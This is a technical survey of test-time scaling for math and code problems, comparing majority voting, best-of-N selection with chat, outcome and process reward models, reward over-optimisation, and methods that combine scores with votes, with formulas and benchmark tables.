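Suppose a reward model's only flaw affects the top one in 10,000 samples. With 256 samples, the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which an experiment could easily miss, but with 10,000 samples it can lower accuracy by up to 63 points.

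## Why do the gains stop or reverse?

Accuracy can stall as samples are added under both majority voting and best-of-N, but for different reasons. Extra samples make the vote counts more precise, so the result of a majority vote depends more and more on what the generator usually produces. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring sample, which comes from a rarer and rarer part of the generator's output as N grows.

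### Voting settles on the most common answer

With enough samples, a majority vote picks the generator's most probable answer, even if it is wrong, as the AIME results showed. This happens because, by the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give an answer approaches the generator's probability of giving it.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, estimated how soon this happens for Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two leading answers. After $k$ samples, the observed share of an answer with probability $p$ is typically off by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. If the two answers have to be at least two such errors apart on each side, the vote needs

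$$k>\frac{4\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}+\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The right-hand side is at most $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$. By this rough estimate, 64 samples can separate two answers whose probabilities differ by 0.25, but a difference of 0.05 can take up to 1,600. An oracle needs far fewer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that if the correct answer leads by $\Delta$, an oracle succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ after at most $2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta$ samples. For a lead of 0.05 and a 95% chance of success, that is about 120 samples.

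Most of the gain from voting came early. Minerva reached 97% of its final voting accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. With 256 samples per problem, the 62-billion-parameter version solved 43.4% of MATH by voting, while its coverage was 84.5%. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that coverage would still be above 68% after excluding solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The right answer was among the five most common answers on 64.9% of problems. On about a fifth of the problems, the generator therefore gave the right answer fairly often but gave some wrong answer more often. More samples would change the order only where the two were nearly tied.

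Voting can also get worse with more samples. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers. On any single question, extra votes make the model's more likely answer more likely to win, but average accuracy over a test can change direction. In one example, a model is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 60% with one sample, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five, because at first the vote gains more on the easier questions than it loses on the harder ones. With 21 samples, accuracy falls to 61.0%. With still more samples it approaches 60%, as the vote gets nearly every easier question right and nearly every harder one wrong.

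### The highest scores decide best-of-N

For best-of-N, take a single problem and let $p$ be the share of the generator's samples that are correct. Let $f(x)$ be the density of scores among correct samples and $g(x)$ the density among incorrect ones. If the winning sample has score $x$, the chance that it is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\frac{p\,f(x)}{p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,g(x)}$$

The winning score rises as N grows, so eventually only the ratio $f/g$ among very high scores matters. This ratio is the slope of the receiver operating characteristic curve at the end where the threshold accepts only the top-scoring samples. Pairwise accuracy and AUC summarise the whole curve, so they give little information about that end. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also relates a selection method's shortfall to this curve and to the generator's coverage.

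Three hypothetical reward models show how much the tails of the score distributions matter. Each scores solutions to a problem on which 10% of samples are correct, and each ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one 81% or 82% of the time.

In the "equal spread" case, correct and incorrect solutions both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and correct ones score 1.25 points higher on average. The ratio $f/g$ is $e^{1.25x-0.78}$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases, so best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows.

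In the "exponential" case, incorrect solutions have exponentially distributed scores with rate 1, and correct ones have the same distribution shifted up by 1 point. Above a score of 1, both densities shrink at the same rate, so the ratio of the correct density to the incorrect one stays at $e$. The chance that a winning score above 1 belongs to a correct solution is therefore $0.1e/(0.1e+0.9)$, or about 23%, however high the score is.

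In the "wide errors" case, correct solutions have normally distributed scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while incorrect ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Incorrect solutions score lower on average but vary more, so they make up most of the extreme scores. The ratio of correct to incorrect solutions peaks at a score of about 2.7 and then falls towards zero, and so does accuracy.

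| Samples | Equal spread | Exponential | Wide errors | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 23% | 23% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 8% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 23% | under 1% | over 99% |

With ten samples, the exponential and wide-errors models are equally accurate. With more samples, one stays level and the other loses nearly all its accuracy, but an experiment that stopped at ten would not show this.

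Real scores may not follow any of these distributions. A generator that samples at random can in principle write almost any text, so with unlimited samples best-of-N would return the highest-scoring text possible, and accuracy on each problem would end at 0% or 100%. In practice, accuracy depends on how $f$ and $g$ compare over the scores that a few hundred or a few thousand samples can reach.

A benchmark averages over problems with different tails and different values of $p$. Suppose a third of the problems behave like the equal-spread case and two-thirds like the wide-errors case. Average accuracy is then 27% with 10 or 100 samples and 29% with 1,000. The curve looks almost flat, although accuracy on every problem is moving towards 100% or 0%. The flat curves for ArmoRM up to 10,000 samples could hide similar movements.

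Code selectors that accept or reject programs have a ceiling for much the same reason. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts a correct candidate with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, now a single number. The selector submits a random accepted candidate. Its chance of success is the chance that the checker accepts anything, multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

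$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}\Big[1-\big(1-\tau p-f(1-p)\big)^N\Big]$$

With few samples, an imperfect checker does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong candidate. With many, the success rate levels off at the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose a set of tests accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. If one program in ten is correct, the ceiling is 67%, but if only one in a hundred is correct, it is 15%. Hard problems, where few candidates are correct, need many samples and also have the lowest ceilings.

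### Rare wrong answers at the top

Li and colleagues found that the top-scoring wrong solution usually has a rare answer. On most MATH-500 problems, fewer than five samples shared that answer, even though a common wrong answer has many more chances at the top score. This suggests that real reward models are unreliable at the highest scores.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that reward models learn from pairs of typical good and bad responses, while more sampling brings in unusual responses unlike those in the pairs. The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. If most wrong answers were rare anyway, the top-scoring one would usually be rare too, so a fair test would compare it with a randomly chosen wrong sample.

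They also found that the selected answer changed from right to wrong more often as N grew. This happened with every method, but the increase was larger for reward models than for voting. Overall accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples, so a similar number of problems must have switched from wrong to right after that point. The plateau therefore seems to result from gains and losses cancelling out, as in the mixed benchmark above.

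*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about rare answers. Di and colleagues drew 500 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model built for mathematics. Each answer's score was the average over the solutions that reached it. Choosing the highest-scoring answer solved 83.6% of the problems. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when they first discarded every answer that appeared only once (below 0.3% of the samples), a net gain of about 12 problems out of 500. With the same reward model on the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000.

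Another way to vary the number of unusual solutions is to change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generator's choices are. As Li and colleagues raised the temperature, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily for both generators they tested, while majority voting and oracle accuracy stayed about level until the temperature passed roughly 0.9. The wrong answers also became more scattered.

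This fits the idea that reward models overrate unusual mistakes, but another possible cause is that a higher temperature reduces the share of correct samples. Majority voting still works if the right answer remains the most common, and an oracle needs only one correct sample, but best-of-N accuracy is more likely to fall. In the exponential example, halving $p$ from 10% to 5% cuts the ceiling from 23% to 13%, even if the reward model stays the same.

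More variety helps when an oracle selects the answer. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 programs for each MBPP problem. Varying the instructions in the prompt raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%, but they found no such benefit under majority voting. A setting that improves coverage can still make a reward model's picks worse, so coverage is a poor guide to how much randomness to use.

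### A formula for over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of this effect predate most of the reward models discussed so far and concern the general quality of replies, not correctness. Because human judgements of quality are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N to select replies by the proxy's score and measured their quality with the gold model.

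To describe how hard best-of-N selects, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected replies has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N it depends only on the number of samples $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gain in gold score over an unselected reply closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

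Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the results well with up to 60,000.

The decline is gradual because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$. If a proxy's gain peaks at 100 samples, the formula predicts 86% of that gain at 10 samples, 92% at 1,000, 56% at 60,000 and none at about five million. Around the peak, a tenfold increase in samples changes quality so little that researchers could easily mistake the start of a decline for a plateau.

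Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection improved the replies less, and the gold score peaked at almost the same number of samples.

Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the decline, at least if it is normally distributed. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normal with equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so selecting for higher scores raises quality by less than it raises the score, but doesn't lower it. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may have learned that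 longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Noise with longer tails can do more harm. In the exponential example, the noise doesn't depend on whether a solution is correct, and correct solutions get one extra point, yet accuracy stalls at 23%. If the tails were so long that one extra point made no difference among the highest scores, accuracy would rise and then fall back to 10%, the level of a random pick. Independent noise of this sort can't push accuracy below that level, so it can't explain Starling-RM-34B's worse-than-random picks on MATH.

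Gao and colleagues' formula doesn't transfer directly to math and code because it allows losses to grow forever. Their gold score has no upper or lower limit, but correctness is either 1 or 0. The general approach has still held up with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law, which builds on how the amount of preference data limits a proxy's accuracy, had an $r^2$ of 97% to 99%.

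### What a small average error can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what best-of-N can guarantee when all that is known about a reward model is its average error. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared difference between its score and the true quality, averaged over the generator's own samples. For a problem on which a share $p$ of the samples is correct, one of their theorems limits how far accuracy can fall below 100%:

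$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\; e^{-pN}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term, which accounts for the risk that no sample is correct, shrinks quickly as N grows. The second, which accounts for the risk that the reward model overrates a bad sample, grows with N.

A small average error gives little protection when many solutions are sampled. If correct solutions should score 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong solution can outscore a correct one only if the reward model's score for one of them is off by at least half a point. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, at most 0.4% of samples can have an error that large. The chance that a set includes such a sample is at most 4% for 10 samples, but it can reach 33% for 100 and 98% for 1,000.

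The theorem also suggests that the best number of samples is about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/p$, ignoring constants. With the same error, that is about 35 samples if one in ten is correct and about 350 if one in a hundred is. At 350 samples the second term is about 0.6, so the theorem guarantees very little on hard problems. A user also doesn't know $p$ or $\varepsilon$ for a new problem.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a better proof couldn't remove the growing term in general. For essentially any N, some combination of generator, reward model and true quality makes the shortfall grow roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. This is a worst case, and in the equal-spread example more samples always help. A low average error therefore can't rule out a decline, but the theorem doesn't show that one will occur with a particular reward model.

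Their alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, avoids giving everything to the top score. It sets a threshold $\lambda$ and returns a sample with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A setting $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' formula, fixes the threshold through the condition

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max\big(r(x,y_i)-\lambda,\,0\big)}{\beta}=1$$

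In the eight-sample example from the first section, best-of-8 always returned the overrated wrong solution, which scored 0.80. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.43, and only that solution and the two correct ones, which scored 0.70 and 0.60, exceed it. The method selects the wrong solution 46% of the time and the correct ones 33% and 21% of the time, so it selects a correct solution 54% of the time. A very small $\beta$ would give the same result as best-of-N, and a large one would make the choice nearly random.

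Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model. As N grew, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, even though the scores of the selected solutions kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, both scores and accuracy levelled off. For a fixed $\beta$, the theory guarantees a minimum accuracy however many samples a user draws. Accuracy can still drop to that minimum, and a poor choice of $\beta$ makes the minimum low. Unlike methods that pool scores across samples, InferenceTimePessimism also ignores how many samples share an answer.

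## Do reward models trained on checked math close the gap?

Reward models trained on checked math solutions still miss many correct solutions, but they usually pick better than a majority vote, which chat reward models seldom do. In a 2024 comparison with eight samples per problem, the best math-trained model recovered nearly two-thirds of the gap between a random sample and the oracle, while the vote recovered a little over 40%.

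### Labels for whole solutions

Outcome reward models learn from solutions that an automatic check has marked right or wrong by their final answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, trained one on about 618,000 problems in English and Chinese, with six solutions to each. They dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. For a problem with $k$ right solutions, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the $k(6-k)$ pairs of a right and a wrong solution.

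The answer check can mislabel solutions. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) sampled solutions from 14 language models and compared them with answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which can be wrong. The program that compares answers also rejects some correct ones because of their format, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2. To avoid mislabelled solutions, the researchers scored all the solutions with Qwen's reward model, then drew their training examples from the highest-scoring "right" solutions and the lowest-scoring "wrong" ones. This improved the finished reward model's picks by only 0.3 points over drawing examples at random.

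### Labels for single steps

Step labels can catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but they cost more. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in roughly 75,000 solutions to MATH problems.

Rollouts are a cheaper source of step labels. The developer cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose 4 of 16 completions do. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so this step gets 1. A "soft" label is the success rate, here 0.25. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on such rates directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, proposed a label between the two:

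$$\text{label}=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\eta g_m}\right)$$

Here $g_m$ is 1 if completion $m$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With $\eta=2$, the step gets 0.48. Values of $\eta$ near 0 give the soft label, and very large values give the hard label. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on each kind of label. The model trained on their own label picked solutions best, by about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 to 3 points on MATH.

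A success rate also depends on how easy the problem is. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time unaided, even a useless first step will get a soft label of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract the unaided success rate. A partial solution that raises success from 10% to 50% gets 0.40, and one that raises it from 70% to 75% gets 0.05. They then rescale this gain and average it over six small models.

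The step scores then have to be reduced to one score for the solution. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which would give 0.36. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest, 0.5, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last, 0.9. Multiplying penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 each also give 0.36.

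### The results from 2023 and 2024

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Majority voting chose the correct answer on 69.6% of the problems, an outcome reward model on 72.4% and a process reward model on 78.2%. The process model was 43 problems ahead of majority voting, and the outcome model was 14 ahead.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on shared training data. They trained small reward models on step labels from their large process model, which replaced human labellers, on that model's judgments of whole solutions, or on final-answer checks. In best-of-500 selection, the models trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. Those trained on whole-solution judgments also did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, though both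 methods give one label per solution. Some of the outcome model's weakness therefore came from wrong labels rather than missing detail about steps. Lightman and colleagues think this problem is worse on MATH because faulty reasoning reaches the right answer unusually often there.

OpenAI gave a similar comparison in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of the reasoning model o1. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. The scorer beat the vote by about 1.4 problems on a 15-problem exam. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the scorer, and the vote used far fewer samples. Votes usually gain little beyond 64 samples, so the difference in sample count probably explains only part of the lead.

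### Chat and math reward models on the same samples

*AceMath* includes the comparison missing from the earlier experiments. Eight generators each wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven math benchmarks. The researchers drew eight of each problem's 64 solutions at random, had each selector choose one, and averaged the results over 100 draws. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

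| Selector | Kind | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Chat | 74.2 | 39.1 | 62.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | Chat | 79.0 | 40.5 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Chat | 74.9 | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| Majority vote | – | 83.1 | 42.7 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-o1-PRM 7B | Process | 86.6 | 46.5 | 66.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Outcome | 85.5 | 46.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Outcome | 86.6 | 47.2 | 68.5 |
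| AceMath-72B-RM | Outcome | 86.7 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| Oracle | – | 91.8 | 59.0 | 77.2 |

On average, every math reward model does better than majority voting and every chat reward model does worse. The two Skywork-Reward models were trained on a lot of unchecked math but still score eight or nine points below majority voting on MATH-500, so that kind of training doesn't seem to be enough.

The table doesn't give the accuracy of a random sample, which is needed to calculate how much of the gap each method closes. Single-answer scores in the Qwen2.5-Math report average about 56% for these generators, with a closely related model substituted for one of them. If a random sample is that accurate, the better Skywork-Reward model closes about 32% of the gap, majority voting 42% and AceMath-72B-RM 64%.

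The mixed set of solutions may help the math models a little. Some of the eight generators are much stronger than others, so a reward model can score better by recognising a strong generator's style. At least four of the eight also produced training solutions for AceMath's reward models.

The difference is larger still when a reward model has to pick the one correct solution out of ten. On RewardMath, a benchmark of this kind, ArmoRM succeeds 20.5% of the time and AceMath-72B-RM 68.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the older RewardBench math pairs, ArmoRM scores slightly higher, with 98.7% to AceMath-72B-RM's 97.1%.

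The Qwen team tested its reward model on one generator at a time, with eight samples per problem. Averages over the same seven benchmarks, again in percent:

| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | Math reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

The reward model's lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.6 as the generator grows. With the largest generator, majority voting scores higher on two of the seven benchmarks, including by 4.8 points on the science questions of MMLU STEM. On OlympiadBench, which is much harder for the generator, the reward model still leads by 4.4 points. The largest generator makes fewer mistakes for the reward model to catch, and a reward model of the same size and family may well miss some of them.

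Drawing more samples improves accuracy slowly. When AceMath-72B-RM picked among solutions by AceMath's own 7-billion-parameter generator, average accuracy rose from 72.6% with eight samples to 74.4% with 128. Accuracy did not decline in that range, though Cobbe and colleagues' verifier and the smaller AceMath reward model both got worse with still more samples.

### Labels, base model and size

AceMath-7B-RM beats the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward by 5.1 points on average, but the two differ in base model and training problems as well as in labels. *CodeScaler* reports a cleaner test on code, in which further training on checked programs improved a chat reward model's picks by 3 points.

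Increasing the reward model from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 2.1 points, less than that 5.1-point difference but more than the other choices AceMath tested. Starting from AceMath's own solver instead of Qwen's added about 0.5 points, as did using the Bradley-Terry loss instead of cross-entropy on the smaller model. The larger model gained most on MMLU STEM, where judging answers requires college-level science. It scored 87.0% there, compared with 80.8% for the smaller model. In a separate series of reward models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, extra training data helped every size on GSM8K but did almost nothing for the two smallest on MMLU STEM and OlympiadBench, apparently because they didn't understand the mathematics well enough to learn to check it.

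Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, also found that larger process reward models did better, with diminishing returns. To compare labels, they trained reward models on 400,000 examples from each of three datasets. One dataset kept only steps on which several language models agreed about where the error was. The reward model trained on it beat majority voting and the models trained on the two unfiltered datasets.

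The advantage of step labels over answer labels is less clear than it was in 2023. *Reasoning State Propagation* compares the two on one base model, Qwen3-4B, by averaging best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 over six generators and 8 to 128 samples. A single attempt scores 64.4%. Selecting with the reward model raises this to 72.0% with step labels alone, 74.2% with answer labels alone and 74.4% with both. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for judging individual steps, the scores are 58.3, 56.2 and 65.8 in the same order, so adding step labels to answer labels helps far more with judging steps than with selecting solutions. The comparison isn't even, because the researchers used only a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' step labels and a larger supply of answer labels. But answer labels are cheap, so a developer would normally have more of them.

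### Which problems can a verifier still win?

Zhou and colleagues compared best-of-N selection with a majority-vote baseline on MATH-500, Chinese college entrance problems and AIME 2025, using solutions from four generators and up to 128 samples. Accuracy with majority voting often levelled off as samples were added, while accuracy with the reward model trained on gains usually kept rising and was the best or close to it. It also kept rising on solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a stronger generator than any used to produce the reward model's training data. AIME has only 30 problems, so its curves are too noisy to support firm conclusions.

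Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, shows where such gains come from. Korman trained an inverse model that takes a problem and an answer and produces the reasoning that leads to that answer. Training pushes the model to assign higher probability to the reasoning behind correct answers than to the reasoning behind wrong ones. A sample's score is the probability the model assigns to its reasoning given its answer, averaged per token.

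The generator, Qwen3-0.6B, made 32 attempts at each problem. Korman kept only problems with both right and wrong attempts, and split them by whether the right attempts were in the majority. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each selector picked a right attempt.

| Problems | Number | Random | Vote | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mostly right | 331 | 84.8 | 99.7 | 92.7 |
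| GSM8K, mostly wrong | 141 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| Countdown, mostly right | 2,096 | 81.6 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Countdown, mostly wrong | 1,387 | 19.6 | 38.8 | 92.9 |

Majority voting is always right when more than half the samples share the correct answer, so a verifier can only improve on it on the other problems. On GSM8K, the inverse model solves about 27 more problems than voting does where most samples are wrong, but 23 fewer where most are right. The chat reward model in Li and colleagues' experiments also did worse than voting on easy problems.

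The inverse model recovers 93% of the gap on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target, compared with 35% on GSM8K. Each Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, so it reveals most of the solution, and anyone can check it by calculating its value. Correct expressions can also differ, which may split the vote. The GSM8K result is probably closer to what a verifier can do on ordinary math problems, at least with a model this small.

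### Reading all the solutions together

A reward model scores each solution separately, whereas in generative selection a language model reads all the candidates, reasons about them in writing and picks the best one. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to do this by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it picked a correct solution. The training sets came from 37,000 hard math problems, and at most half the candidates in any set were correct, so that the selector couldn't succeed by following the majority.

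The table averages accuracy over 90 problems, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with eight samples each.

| Generator | One answer | Vote | Selector before training | Selector after training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 |

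Before training, the small selector was barely better than a single answer. Afterwards it recovered 63% to 73% of the gap, compared with 43% to 52% for majority voting. The base model stayed the same, so the improvement is due to the training. The improvement also carried over to the two larger generators, although all the training solutions came from the smallest.

Most of the lead over majority voting comes from HMMT, the hardest of the three contests for these generators, where the selector was 5 to 11 points ahead. On the AIME problems it led by two points or less, which is within the variation between runs. The selector also uses a lot of compute for its size, since it may write up to 16,384 tokens before it picks a solution, while a scoring model reads each solution once.

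### Other subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether findings about math reward models hold in other fields. They trained outcome and process models from the same base models, each in two versions. One version outputs a score directly, and the other writes out a check of the solution before its verdict.

On math, with 16 samples per problem, the results agreed with those of Lightman and colleagues. Among the models that output a score directly, process reward models beat outcome reward models, and an outcome model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than majority voting. Training on checked labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will beat majority voting if its base model is weak.

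The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 fields including law and health. The direct outcome model did as well as the direct process model, the written process model did worse, and the written outcome model was best overall. All of them had trained on all 14 fields, so the experiment doesn't show how well models trained only on math would do in other fields. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested the models within one field at a time, the two direct models got much worse, while the written ones got only slightly worse.

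Process models struggle partly because their errors add up over long solutions. A model that wrongly rejects a sound step 2% of the time has a 0.82 probability of passing every step of a sound ten-step solution, but only 0.36 for fifty steps. Process models also usually learn to treat everything after a mistake as wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, and process models judged these especially badly. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes like this. The *Reasoning State Propagation* experiments used reward models to choose among solutions from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A reward model trained on human step labels scored 46.0%, below the 51.6% for a single attempt, while one trained on answer labels scored 62.4%. However, the single-attempt score is oddly low for a reasoning model on MATH-500, so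 something else, such as a length limit, may have affected all three figures.

Some skill carries over from math to code. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a selector on code. On LiveCodeBench programs by Qwen3-1.7B, where a single attempt solved 33.5%, the math-trained selector reached 36.5%, the code-trained one 36.8%, and the oracle 45.6%. With the larger generators, neither selector added more than 1.4 points. The code-trained selector helped little with math and did worse than majority voting on every AIME comparison.

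Chen and colleagues likewise trained one process reward model on math and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and tested them on four code benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Generator | One program | Vote | Trained on math | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

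The math-trained model did slightly better than the code-trained model with all three generators. Its ability to judge code must have come mostly from the base model, which was trained on a great deal of code before any reward training. The code-trained model might also have done better if its training steps had been labelled by running the programs instead of by a language model.

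## Does combining scores with votes beat either alone?

On math, combining scores with votes usually beats either alone. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) paired three general reward models with three generators on MATH-500. Two methods that combine scores with votes beat both plain voting and best-of-N in all nine pairings, and they beat voting by about three points on average. But combining can do worse than voting when the scores are poor, and it can miss a correct answer that the generator rarely produces.

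### One set of samples, two possible outcomes

Suppose a generator writes ten solutions to a problem and a reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Answer | Samples | Scores | Sum | Average | Wins in best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| 24 | 4 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 60.4% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 27.1% |

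If 24 is correct, majority voting wrongly picks 36, and best-of-10 wrongly picks 7 because of one extreme score. Three methods that combine scores with votes pick 24. The weighted vote picks the answer with the largest total score. Majority of the Bests repeatedly draws a few samples, here three, keeps the highest-scoring one each time, and returns the answer it keeps most often. Best-of-Majority discards rare answers, here the one that appears only once, and then picks the remaining answer with the highest average score.

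If 7 is correct, best-of-10 is right and all three combined methods are wrong. The answers and scores are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can get both right. Combining helps if rare answers with very high scores are usually wrong, which is plausible because reward models seem least reliable at their highest scores.

### Weighting each vote by its score

As the number of samples grows, a weighted vote with positive scores settles on the answer with the largest product

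$$p(a)\,\bar r(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$ and $\bar r(a)$ is their average score. Li and colleagues use this product to explain why pooling helps. If a wrong answer appears three times and scores twice as high on average as the correct one, the correct answer needs only seven samples to win.

A common wrong answer can win because of the same product. Di and colleagues prove that for any fixed weighting rule that increases with the score, there is a problem on which the weighted vote keeps failing however many samples a user draws, even if every score is exact. Their proof relies on a wrong answer that deserves partial credit. Suppose 10% of samples give the correct answer, which scores 1, 40% give a wrong answer that scores 0.5, and the rest score 0. If the scores are used as weights, the wrong answer gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the correct one gets 0.10.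 Best-of-N with the same scores would succeed as soon as it had one correct sample.

Ordinary math grading gives no partial credit, so exact scores would be 1 or 0. Wrong answers would then get no weight, and this weighted vote would succeed whenever a correct sample existed. If the weights were $e^{r}$ instead, a wrong solution would count as 1 and a correct one as about 2.7, so a wrong answer three times as common as the correct one would win. The theorem also requires the correct answer to be fairly rare, at most 20% of samples in the partial-credit example. Unlike exact grading, real reward models give wrong solutions middling scores, so the same failure can happen on math.

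In their 32-sample comparison, Li and colleagues included a vote weighted by normalised scores from the original Skywork-Reward 8B. On MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted vote scored 53%, compared with 47% for best-of-N and 57% for the plain vote. Over six combinations of generator and benchmark, it beat the plain vote twice, tied twice and lost twice. Its clearest success on MATH-500 was with Qwen2.5-3B, where it scored 67%, compared with 64% for the plain vote and 65% for best-of-N.

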